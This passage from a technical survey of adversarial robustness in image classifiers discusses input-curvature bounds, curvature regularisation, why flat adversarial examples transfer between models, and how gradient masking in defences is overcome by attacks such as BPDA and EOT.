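| 10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

With the same gradient and loss at the image, raising the curvature from 0 to 100 cuts the distance needed for a successful attack to about an eighth. The two bounds also move closer together. When the curvature is very high, both approach √(2c/ν), and the gradient hardly matters. At ν = 100, this expression equals 0.14.

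The bounds can fail badly where the network is very confident, because the loss there is far from quadratic. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 logits and this lead, the margin, falls at a constant rate of 1 per unit of distance. The boundary is then 10 units away. Softmax makes both the slope and the curvature of the loss about 0.00005 at the image, so the formula gives a lower bound of about 174. Applying the formula to the margin instead of the loss avoids the error. The threshold is then zero, c is 10, the slope is 1 and the curvature is 0, so the lower bound is 10, which matches the true distance.

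### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether adversarial training lowers curvature in practice. They took trained ResNet-18 networks and trained them further on DeepFool examples, for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Starting from trained networks let them attribute any change to the adversarial examples. They then used finite differences to compute all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 random test images, and averaged them.

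The extra training greatly reduced the curvature on both data sets. In one plot, the original network's largest eigenvalues fall outside the vertical axis, which runs from −0.04 to 0.06. The decision boundary also became flatter and moved farther from the images, which agrees with Paiton and colleagues' later measurements of the boundary itself.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, compared curvature and robustness across a series of related networks. They trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks and connected each pair by a curved path through the space of weights, along which the loss on natural images stayed low and varied little. At nine points on the path, they attacked the network with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The loss under attack rose and fell along the path, and the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian closely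 followed it. Even between two adversarially trained networks, the path passed through less robust ones.

Zhao and colleagues explain the correlation with a proposition that assumes a constant loss on natural images, a quadratic loss around each image, and a gradient that points along the top eigenvector. The evidence is still correlational, and the gradient may account for part of the correlation. With two competing classes, doubling the slope of the margin at the same confidence quadruples the softmax part of the largest eigenvalue, so a network with steep logits will have a high eigenvalue even if its decision boundaries are flat.

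### Why several steps succeed where one fails

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network before and after the extra training, with perturbations limited to ε = 4/255. The table shows its accuracy under each attack.

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool (ℓ∞ version) | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

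The original network's accuracy was 38% after a single attack step and almost zero after 20. On the fine-tuned network, 20 steps lowered accuracy by only 4.1 percentage points more than a single step did. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note the paradox that the fine-tuned network is more robust yet easier to attack, in the sense that a simple attack does nearly as well as an elaborate one.

A quadratic example, not taken from the published studies, shows how curvature produces this pattern. Suppose the gradient has length 1, the Hessian has a single non-zero eigenvalue of 100, and the cosine between the gradient and the corresponding eigenvector u is 0.43. A step of length α along the gradient raises the loss by α + ½ · 100 · 0.43² · α². The step must have length 0.28 to raise the loss by 1, although the table of bounds shows that a change of length 0.14 would be enough. The one-step attack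 needs the extra length because much of its step is in directions in which the loss rises slowly.

An attack that recomputes the gradient corrects this quickly. After a step of 0.1, the gradient's component along u grows from 0.43 to 4.73, while its component in other directions stays at 0.90. The cosine between the new gradient and u is 0.98, so the next step points nearly along the direction of fastest growth.

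If the curvature is 1 and the cosine is 0.90, as it was after fine-tuning, a single step along the original gradient must be 0.76 long to succeed. The shortest successful change is at least 0.73 long, so recomputing the gradient can save at most about 4% of the distance. The saving is small because low curvature keeps the original gradient reliable over the whole distance, and alignment makes it point in nearly the best direction.

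If PGD is much stronger than FGSM against a network, the gradient must change considerably within the permitted distance. Similar performance is weaker evidence that the gradient stays nearly constant, because both attacks can fail when the gradients are uninformative.

### Training for low curvature

Adversarial training might produce low curvature as a side effect while protecting the network in some other way. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks for low curvature directly, with a method they call curvature regularisation (CURE). A natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z. Averaging over many directions would be expensive, and most of them have little curvature, so CURE uses one direction that tends to have a lot:

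L_r = ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², with z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖

The penalty L_r measures how much the gradient changes when the image moves a short distance h in the FGSM direction. Training minimises ℓ + γL_r, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. FGSM training moves the image in the same direction but lowers the loss at the new point, while CURE reduces the change in the gradient.

A ResNet-18 started with 94.9% accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images and 0% under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. After 20 epochs of CURE, its accuracy was 81.2% on natural images and 36.3% under attack, compared with 79.4% and 43.7% for adversarial training. For the larger WideResNet-28×10, accuracy under attack was 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. The curvature fell throughout CURE training as accuracy under attack rose, and the final eigenvalues were very similar to those after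 adversarial fine-tuning.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also checked that the networks' robustness was not just due to gradients that were hard for attacks to use. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the larger network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Its accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them directly.

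CURE changes the curvature deliberately, so it gives better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. But it does not separate curvature from gradient size, because a network can also lower the penalty by making its logits less steep. CURE also controls the gradient only over a step of 1.5 pixel levels in ℓ2 length, while an attack that changes every value by eight levels moves the image about 300 times as far. Curvature beyond that step may partly explain why CURE still does worse than adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from higher-order effects or badly chosen settings.

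### Newer results for the same network

Training methods have improved since then, and AutoAttack has become the standard test. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) gives results for many methods on the same architecture, data set and attack limit. The table compares some of these results with the older figures.

| Training method, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Natural images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
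|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 81.2% | 36.3% | Did not yet exist |
| Adversarial training (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 79.4% | 43.7% | Did not yet exist |
| ELLE-A (You and Lee) | 82.1% | 46.4% | 43.5% |
| PGD adversarial training (You and Lee) | 81.5% | 52.3% | 48.3% |
| The same with the quadratic bound (You and Lee) | 80.2% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| TRADES (You and Lee) | 82.1% | 53.4% | 50.2% |

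ELLE-A is the method in this list most similar to CURE. It uses fast adversarial training, which relies on one-step attacks, and adds a penalty on departures from local linearity. TRADES trains a network to give similar outputs before and after an attack. CURE's 36.3% is now 16 points below ordinary PGD training in the same test, and AutoAttack would probably lower it further, as it did for every other method here. CURE is no longer competitive as a defence, but it is still useful evidence about curvature.

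The quadratic bound is a replacement for the loss in adversarial training. Write f(x) for the list of logits and Δ for the change in the logits that an attack causes. You and Lee prove that the loss after the attack is at most

L(f(x)) + Δᵀ∇_f L(f(x)) + ¼‖Δ‖²

and they minimise this bound instead of the loss itself. The factor ¼ comes from a Hessian, but one taken with respect to the logits. Its largest eigenvalue never exceeds ½, whatever the network. The input Hessian also depends on how strongly the logits respond to the pixels, and training can reduce that response.

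To see whether it did, You and Lee measured the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian at 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Networks trained with the bound generally had smaller eigenvalues, and most resisted AutoAttack better. Among the fast training methods, FGSM-CKPT's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 37.2% to 41.5%, but FGSM-RS's fell from 43.3% to 38.5%. You and Lee attribute the drop to the poor quality of the adversarial examples FGSM-RS trains on, which may lead the bound to smooth the loss in places that do not matter.

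### Other quantities called curvature

Some research on robustness measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. A small weight Hessian means the loss changes little when the weights change, which researchers often associate with good performance on new data. The weight Hessian does not measure how the loss changes when the image changes.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) use this kind of Hessian in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied the largest second derivative of the activation function, the function each unit applies to its input. This value measures how sharply the function bends. They trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with three adversarial training methods, and repeated the ResNet-18 tests on CIFAR-100. Robustness under AutoAttack was highest when the largest second derivative was between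 4 and 10. The best functions therefore bent more sharply than SiLU, a common smooth activation function with a maximum of only 0.5, but less sharply than ReLU, which has a corner that corresponds to an infinite second derivative.

Yu, Su and Zhu explain the decline above 10 by showing that the diagonal entries of the weight Hessian grow when the units bend too sharply. They attribute the decline below 4 to the network's reduced ability to represent complex functions. Sharper units can also increase the curvature with respect to the input, but these measurements do not show whether that happened. They trained only one network for each setting, so the exact limits of the range are uncertain.

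Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, measure curvature without a Hessian. They feed a video to a network frame by frame and record the network's internal representation of each frame. The curvature is the average angle between one frame-to-frame change in the representation and the next, so it is zero if the representation moves in a straight line.

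Adversarially trained image classifiers represented videos as straighter paths than ordinary classifiers did, and most produced straighter paths than the raw pixels. Among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with straighter paths also better resisted a gradient-based attack from the AutoAttack set. Networks built to withstand other problems, such as blur and noise, did not show this straightening.

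These results concern natural changes between video frames, which differ greatly from adversarial changes. A network that only rotated and rescaled its input would leave all the angles unchanged, so a path that is straighter in the network's representation than in pixel space is not a sign that the network is closer to linear. Harrington and colleagues found another property that accompanies adversarial robustness, but they did not test whether low input curvature causes it.

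### Are networks too linear or not linear enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that making a network more linear around natural images makes it more robust, which they called somewhat surprising given the earlier argument.

Linearity alone does not protect a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its margin is linear and so has no curvature, yet FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The model is vulnerable because the gradient of its margin has a large ℓ1 norm, which adds up small slopes over hundreds of pixels.

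The two positions are compatible if slope and curvature are considered separately. Positive curvature brings the boundary closer at a given slope, as the bounds show, and so does a steeper slope at a given curvature. A robust network needs a small slope and low curvature over the distance an attack can cover, but it must also separate the classes. A single linear function cannot do that while staying nearly flat around every image. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly noted that deep networks, unlike shallow linear models, can at least represent functions that resist attack. Yu, Su and Zhu found that robustness declined with very smooth units, which also suggests that a network needs enough non-linearity to represent such functions.

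The attack results show roughly how much of the loss in accuracy each explanation accounts for. An ordinary ResNet-18 labels about 95% of natural CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ε = 4/255, a single step along the sign of the gradient reduced this to 38%, and 20 steps reduced it to almost zero. The gradient at the natural image was therefore enough to cause about 57 points of the 95-point drop. For the other 38, the attack had to follow the gradient as it changed. One step should account for a larger share of the drop when the attack is smaller, which fits the near-perfect first-order predictions of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues at about 1.3 levels.

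It is still unclear how much protection comes from a smaller gradient and how much from lower curvature, because methods that reduce one tend to reduce the other. Gradient penalties, which have no explicit term for curvature, achieved 92% of the robustness of adversarial training on ImageNet, and CURE, which has no explicit term for gradient size, achieved 83% on CIFAR-10. These percentages come from different networks, data sets and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the two effects.

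After adversarial fine-tuning, a one-step attack did nearly as well as a 20-step attack. Most of the adversarial examples that an attack can still reach lie roughly where a linear approximation would place them. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation therefore fits adversarially fine-tuned networks better than the ordinary networks for which they proposed it.

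## Adversarial examples in flat regions and their transfer between models

Adversarial examples can be stable. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 network using 100-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 16/255, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked images. The wrong label remained 95.1% of the time. The network was trained with the same alterations, so its labels for natural images are also stable under them.

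Most research on stable adversarial examples is motivated by black-box attacks, where examples made on one model (the surrogate) need to transfer to another (the target). Many of these examples fail on the target, and since 2022 a popular explanation has been that ordinary attacks end on sharp peaks of the surrogate's loss.

### Why a sharp peak fails on another model

Two networks trained for the same task have similar but not identical loss surfaces. Suppose that, along one direction, the surrogate's loss for the original label has a peak at a:

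L(x) = L₀ − ½k(x − a)²

Here L₀ is the height of the peak and k is its curvature. The second network's loss has the same shape, but its peak is 0.2 units further along. With two classes, the predicted label is wrong wherever the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The table shows what happens when an adversarial example at position a is transferred from the surrogate to the second network.

| Peak | Height L₀ | Curvature k | Loss on the second network | Largest shift that keeps the wrong label |
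|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and sharp | 3 | 125 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| High and flat | 3 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| Low and flat | 0.75 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Only the adversarial example at the high, flat peak still fools the second network. The largest shift a peak can tolerate is √(2(L₀ − ln 2)/k), where L₀ is the loss at the peak and k is the curvature. At the same height, dividing the curvature by 25 makes this shift five times as large. The low, flat peak tolerates a smaller shift than the sharp one because its loss is lower.

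Shifting the surface by 0.2 has the same effect as moving the image by 0.2 the other way, so in this simple model, an example that tolerates small changes to the image also tolerates small changes to the network. Real networks differ in more than the position of their peaks, and if the target has no peak near the example, flatness on the surrogate does not help.

### Searching for flat regions

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, turned this argument into a search. Instead of raising the loss at a single point, they raise the lowest loss in a neighbourhood around it:

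max over allowed δ of [ min over ‖n‖∞ ≤ r of L(x + δ + n, y) ]

Here n is the change within the neighbourhood that weakens the attack most. A narrow peak scores poorly on this objective because the loss is low a short distance away. The idea resembles sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that searches for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

Qin and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images with a perturbation limit of 16/255. When they made examples on ResNet-50 with BIM, the iterated form of FGSM, 34.6% fooled Inception-v3 and 79.2% fooled DenseNet-121. Searching for flat regions raised these rates to 57.0% and 91.5%. Plots of the loss along random directions showed that the new examples were in flatter regions. The gain depended on the pair of networks, and from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 the rate fell slightly, from 53.7% to 53.0%.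 Targeted attacks remained difficult, and their success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 rose only from 4.5% to 9.5%.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, penalise steepness instead. At random points x′ near the current example, they maximise

L(x′, y) − λ‖∇L(x′, y)‖₂

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is the input Hessian multiplied by a unit vector along ∇L. Ge and colleagues approximate this product from the gradients at two nearby points, the same shortcut that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used around natural images. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding a gradient penalty raised the average success rate on seven other models by 5.3 points for BIM. For a version with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, the gain was 7.2 points.

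This penalty can favor low confidence as well as flatness, because the loss gradient can be small either where the margin changes slowly or where the model assigns a lower probability to the adversarial class.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that Ge and colleagues' method flattened the loss surface but lowered its peak. They attribute the lower peak to random sampling, which gives unstable directions. Their method uses the gradient at each sample to guide the next. It reached regions that were both flat and high, and the resulting examples transferred better than those of earlier attacks. Flattening a peak therefore helps only while the peak stays high enough, as the low, flat peak in the table illustrates.

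### What counts as flat

In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) dispute the belief that flatter adversarial examples necessarily transfer better. They prove an upper bound on the average squared difference between an example's losses on the surrogate and on the target. The bound is the sum of three terms, which measure how much the two models differ on the natural image and how large the surrogate's gradient and second derivatives are at the adversarial example. A small gradient alone does not make the bound small, because the second derivatives can still be large. Their example is the function sin(x²), whose slope is zero at both x = 0 and x ≈ 1.25, but whose second derivative is 2 at the first point and about −6.3 at the second.

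Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "flat". Fan and colleagues measure flatness by the gradient at the example itself, so the top of any smooth peak counts as flat, however sharp. Qin and colleagues consider a whole neighbourhood, which rules out sharp peaks. Fan and colleagues' proposed attack also penalises gradients throughout a neighbourhood, so in practice the two groups look for similar regions.

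A search over a neighbourhood can still go wrong because some regions look flat to an attack but contain sharp areas. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this deceptive flatness and defines two measures of flatness for a neighbourhood of radius ξ. Zeroth-order flatness is the largest change in the loss between the example and any other point in the neighbourhood, and first-order flatness is ξ times the largest gradient length there. The paper's attack combines both measures and outperformed six earlier attacks on ImageNet-compatible images.

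By the mean value theorem, moving an example by at most ξ changes the loss by at most ξ times the largest gradient norm in that neighbourhood. If the first-order measure is truly small, the zeroth-order measure must be small too. A gradient-based search can therefore wrongly identify a region as flat only if it checks too few points or too small a neighbourhood. Deceptive flatness is thus a sampling problem, and combining the two measures probably helps by covering the neighbourhood better.

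### How much the newer methods add

Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*, argue that earlier methods focus too much on the steepest direction near the example. They instead choose a direction by comparing the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones. They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that the models had labelled almost perfectly beforehand. The eight models were four ordinary convolutional networks, two transformers (ViT and Swin) and two adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3.

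The table gives the average success rate on the seven models other than the surrogate. Peng and colleagues' averages are higher because they include the surrogate. GRA is an earlier attack that averages gradients from nearby points but has no gradient penalty.

| Surrogate | Momentum attack | GRA | Fan and colleagues | Ge and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 37.1% | 53.9% | 54.9% | 58.4% | 59.5% |
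| ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 80.5% | 79.2% | 81.9% | 82.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 64.0% | 84.0% | 84.5% | 85.4% | 85.7% |

The newest method gains about 22 points over the momentum attack but only about one point or less over Ge and colleagues' 2023 method. GRA alone achieves 79% to 94% of the 2023 method's improvement over the momentum attack, so most of the gain may come from averaging over a neighbourhood. This is still compatible with the flatness explanation, because Niu and colleagues found that random sampling and averaging flatten the surface even without a penalty.

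Fan and colleagues report that 93.5% of the examples their method made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT, compared with 62.6% for Qin and colleagues' method and 43.1% for the momentum attack. Peng and colleagues measured only 70.8% for Fan and colleagues' method on the same pair of architectures. The choice of images may explain part of the difference. Fan and colleagues drew 10,000 images at random from ImageNet and counted every adversarial example that the target mislabeled as a success, so images that ViT would have mislabeled without the attack could raise the figure.

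Their results also include BSR, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image without explicitly seeking flatness. It fooled ViT with 82.3% of its examples, about 20 percentage points more than Qin and colleagues' method. Explicitly searching for flatness is therefore not the only way to improve transfer, although such transformations might lead to flat regions indirectly.

### The difference between models

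Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, separate flatness from the similarity of the models. They treat the surrogates as a random sample from one population of models and the target as a draw from another. Leaving out constants, their upper bound on the attack's expected failure on the target is

failure on the surrogates + sharpness + model discrepancy + sampling error

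Sharpness is the increase in failure at the worst point near the example. The discrepancy is how differently the two populations respond to inputs that already fool the surrogates. An attacker can reduce sharpness by searching for a flat region, but reducing the discrepancy requires a better choice of surrogates. Zheng and colleagues therefore searched for regions that are flat across several surrogates with different weaknesses, and found that both flatness and surrogate diversity contributed to transfer.

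The bound is more useful for identifying relevant factors than as a numerical guarantee. Its sampling-error term grows with the number of pixel values and shrinks with the number of surrogates. For a CIFAR-10 image and ten surrogates, with the neighbourhood radius numerically equal to the attack limit, this term is about 8, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

Other theories also focus on the models. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* bounds the transfer error using the diversity and complexity of the surrogates. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) cites Yang and colleagues' earlier lower bound on transfer, which depends on how smooth the models are and how similar their gradients are.

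### Shared features as a rival explanation

Networks could have similar gradients because they rely on the same patterns in the data. One widely accepted theory is that networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the class but that a small change to the image can alter. An adversarial example that alters such a pattern should fool any network that uses it. Crawford and colleagues distinguish these examples from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a quirk of one trained network.

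To tell them apart, they trained four more networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. They measured how far an attack moved the four networks' average prediction and divided this by the typical distance between natural images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks also respond as if the class had changed, while a score near 0 indicates a bug. The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.10 for two ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

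| Attack limit | Ordinary training | SAM training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In the ordinary network, most of the smallest adversarial perturbations exploited bugs, but almost none of the larger ones did. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial examples close to the original image are the most fragile.

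Crawford and colleagues also deliberately made examples that fooled one network but not the other four. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, only 3.9% kept the attacker's label and 85.7% returned to the original label. The ordinary PGD examples that survived these transformations had the same perturbation limit of 16/255, so perturbation size cannot explain the difference.

Crawford and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained networks on adversarial examples, each labelled with the wrong class the attacker had randomly chosen for it. Networks trained on ordinary PGD examples correctly labelled 62.0% of natural test images, compared with 11.3% for networks trained on examples designed not to transfer, which is barely better than guessing among ten classes. The ordinary examples therefore contained patterns that help to identify real members of the class the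 attacker chose.

In plots of the loss for the attacker's label, adversarial examples that were bugs lay in sharp minima, while the loss surface around feature-based examples was about as curved as it is around natural images. Differences in confidence may explain part of this contrast.

The SAM results are stronger evidence that sharpness and features are separate weaknesses. SAM greatly reduced the proportion of bugs, but the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61. But SAM controls sharpness with respect to the weights, so its connection to the input Hessian is indirect.

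Crawford and colleagues' score measures transfer between networks, so feature-based examples transfer partly by definition. The experiments with altered images and with training provide independent support. Crawford and colleagues also note that the two kinds of example probably lie on a spectrum.

### Whether flatness causes transfer

Shared features could produce both flatness and transfer. If many networks use a pattern to recognize the adversarial class, adding it to an image may move the image into a broad region that they all assign to that class. A pattern that only one network uses is more likely to lead to a narrow region that the others lack. Searching for flat regions would then improve transfer mainly by steering the attack away from patterns specific to one network.

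The best evidence that flatness itself improves transfer comes from Qin and colleagues and Ge and colleagues, who kept the surrogate fixed and obtained better transfer by changing the search objective. But their searches may also have changed which features the attack used, because an example that works throughout a neighbourhood is less likely to depend on a detail of one network.

Sharp examples can transfer very well to a similar model. Niu and colleagues describe the momentum attack as reaching high, narrow peaks, yet in Peng and colleagues' tests, 91.7% of the examples it made on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121, while only 49.5% fooled ViT. Both targets were tested on the same images, which were equally flat on the surrogate, so the 42-point difference must come from the targets. With Ge and colleagues' flatter examples, the rates were 98.0% and 75.0%. Flatness helped more on ViT, the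 less similar model, as expected from the shifted-peak argument, but a 23-point gap remained.

The feature explanation is incomplete too. Bugs had almost disappeared on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but when Qin and colleagues used 16/255 on ImageNet, only 34.6% of ordinary adversarial examples transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3. Crawford and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture, so their score would not detect features that only some architectures use. Separating the two explanations would require adversarial examples that alter the same features and have the same loss on the surrogate but differ in flatness.

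## Gradient masking and why it does not protect a model

Most white-box attacks follow the input gradient. If that gradient is zero, wrong or random, the attack fails even though adversarial examples lie close to the image. This condition, called gradient masking, has made many published defences look effective when they were not. It can also arise by accident in models that have no defence.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The classifier's output changes only in jumps, so an attack has no useful gradient to follow. But it still misclassifies adversarial examples made using a smoothed version of itself.

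They also described a more general way to get around masking. The attacker gets the target model's labels for some images, trains a substitute on those labels, and attacks the substitute, whose gradients are available. With 800 queries, they trained a logistic regression substitute for a digit classifier hosted by Amazon. The hosted classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the adversarial examples made on the substitute.

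Attacks built on a substitute model can succeed more often than attacks that use the target's own gradients. Papernot and colleagues attacked a network that had been trained on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.3, direct attacks succeeded 10.12% of the time and transferred attacks 38.54%. Direct attackers know everything that transfer attackers know, so their lower success rate must come from a poor search for adversarial examples.

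### Why a small gradient is no protection

If the correct class leads by one logit, multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 makes it lead by 100, and softmax shrinks the loss gradient to almost nothing. The scaling doesn't change any labels or decision boundaries, so the same adversarial examples still fool the network.

Curvature is another reason a small gradient offers little protection. In the curvature bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, c is the rise in loss that an attack needs, g is the input gradient at the image, and ν is the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. The table uses c = 1 and compares the first-order estimate of the smallest successful change, c/‖g‖, with the lower bound on that change for ν = 10.

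| Gradient size ‖g‖ | First-order estimate | Lower bound with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 0 | No finite distance | 0.45 |

Cutting the gradient norm ‖g‖ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the first-order estimate by 100 but raises the second-order value by only about a quarter, to 0.45. The matching upper bound at ‖g‖ = 0.01 is also 0.45, even if the gradient is poorly aligned with the direction of greatest curvature. The curvature would have to be at most 0.018 to guarantee a distance of 10 with this gradient.

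The bound can make a very confident network look safer than it is, unless we apply it to the margin instead of the loss.

### Vanishing gradients

Softmax shrinks the loss gradient as the margin, the correct class's lead in logits, grows. If the gradient of the margin has length 1, the loss gradient has length 0.5 on the decision boundary and about 0.000006 at an image with a margin of 12.

A tiny gradient does not necessarily stop PGD, because the ℓ∞ version uses only the sign of each entry. The attack fails when rounding turns those entries into zeros. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports this failure in classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. For a ResNet-20 trained on clearly marked and blank bubbles, the first gradient that PGD computed was exactly zero for all 1,000 clear test images.

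One image of a mark shows how limited numerical precision can mask a gradient. The network gave the image logits of 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "blank", so the probability of "blank" should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The usual 32-bit number format has full precision only down to about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, and the computed probability was zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, here (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). The chain rule multiplies this zero gradient by the derivatives of the earlier layers, so every pixel's gradient is also zero. A similar mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

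Nobody had designed these networks to resist attacks, but training on an easy task had pushed the logits far apart. Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem by attacking the difference between the two logits, which does not pass through softmax. This is essentially the penalty in Carlini and Wagner's attack. For a ResNet-20 trained on a harder dataset that included ambiguous marks, accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 30.4% when the attack used the usual loss and 0% when it used the logit difference.

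Label smoothing, a training method that replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, can also mask gradients. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that it inflated estimates of robustness even though the gradients were not vanishing, broken or random. The paper's attack takes its directions from a second model whose gradients are not masked.

### Shattered gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls gradients "shattered" when they do not exist or are incorrect. Rounding can cause this because a rounded value stays constant between jumps, which makes its derivative zero almost everywhere. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that networks compressed to low-precision numbers can therefore seem resistant to gradient attacks. An attacker can still craft adversarial examples on the full-precision version and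 transfer them to the compressed one.

Athalye and colleagues developed a more direct method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to compute the output but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Many defences clean the image before classifying it, changing it only slightly. When computing the gradient, the attack can treat this cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged, so the step's derivative is 1. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter less over many steps. The attack works much worse, or not at all, if it also uses the approximation to compute the output.

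In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before a ResNet-50 classifies it. With a compression model called Hyperprior, accuracy on ImageNet was 78.84% under white-box PGD with ε = 4/255, about the same as without an attack. When they trained a second network to imitate the compression and used that network's gradients for the attack, accuracy fell to 0.98%. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers hardly affected the original attack, so that gradient contained almost no useful information.

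A defence called k-winners-take-all deliberately breaks gradients. It replaces ReLUs with a rule that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are largest, which makes the logits jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the correct class's lead over the other classes along a random direction, changing the image by at most 0.1%. The lead stayed roughly constant over short stretches and jumped between them. The gradient gives the slope within one stretch but does not capture the jumps, which account for most of the change over longer distances.

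The paper that introduced the defence reported accuracies under attack of 13.1% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, using only 20 to 40 attack steps. Tramèr and colleagues first tried PGD with 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They then estimated the average slope around each point from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, which is far enough for the average to include the effect of many jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Without the defence, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 usually keeps over 40% accuracy under such an attack, so adding the defence had made the network much weaker.

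### Randomised defences and long computations

Some defences randomly alter the image or the network each time they classify an image. A gradient computed from one random draw may not be useful for the next. The attacker can average the gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). This works because the average gradient equals the gradient of the average loss, and the error in the estimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws.

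Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, tested BaRT, a defence that applies random blurs, noise and colour changes. On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, a ResNet-v2 defended by BaRT had an accuracy of 23.3% against PGD that ignored the defence and 6.0% against PGD with BPDA and EOT. Without any attack, the random changes lowered accuracy on natural images to 50.8%.

Randomness can also cause errors without any perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier that scores each class using ten random samples. When run repeatedly on unaltered test images, it mislabelled them 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until the classifier mislabelled it. Using more samples would fix this but make each prediction slower.

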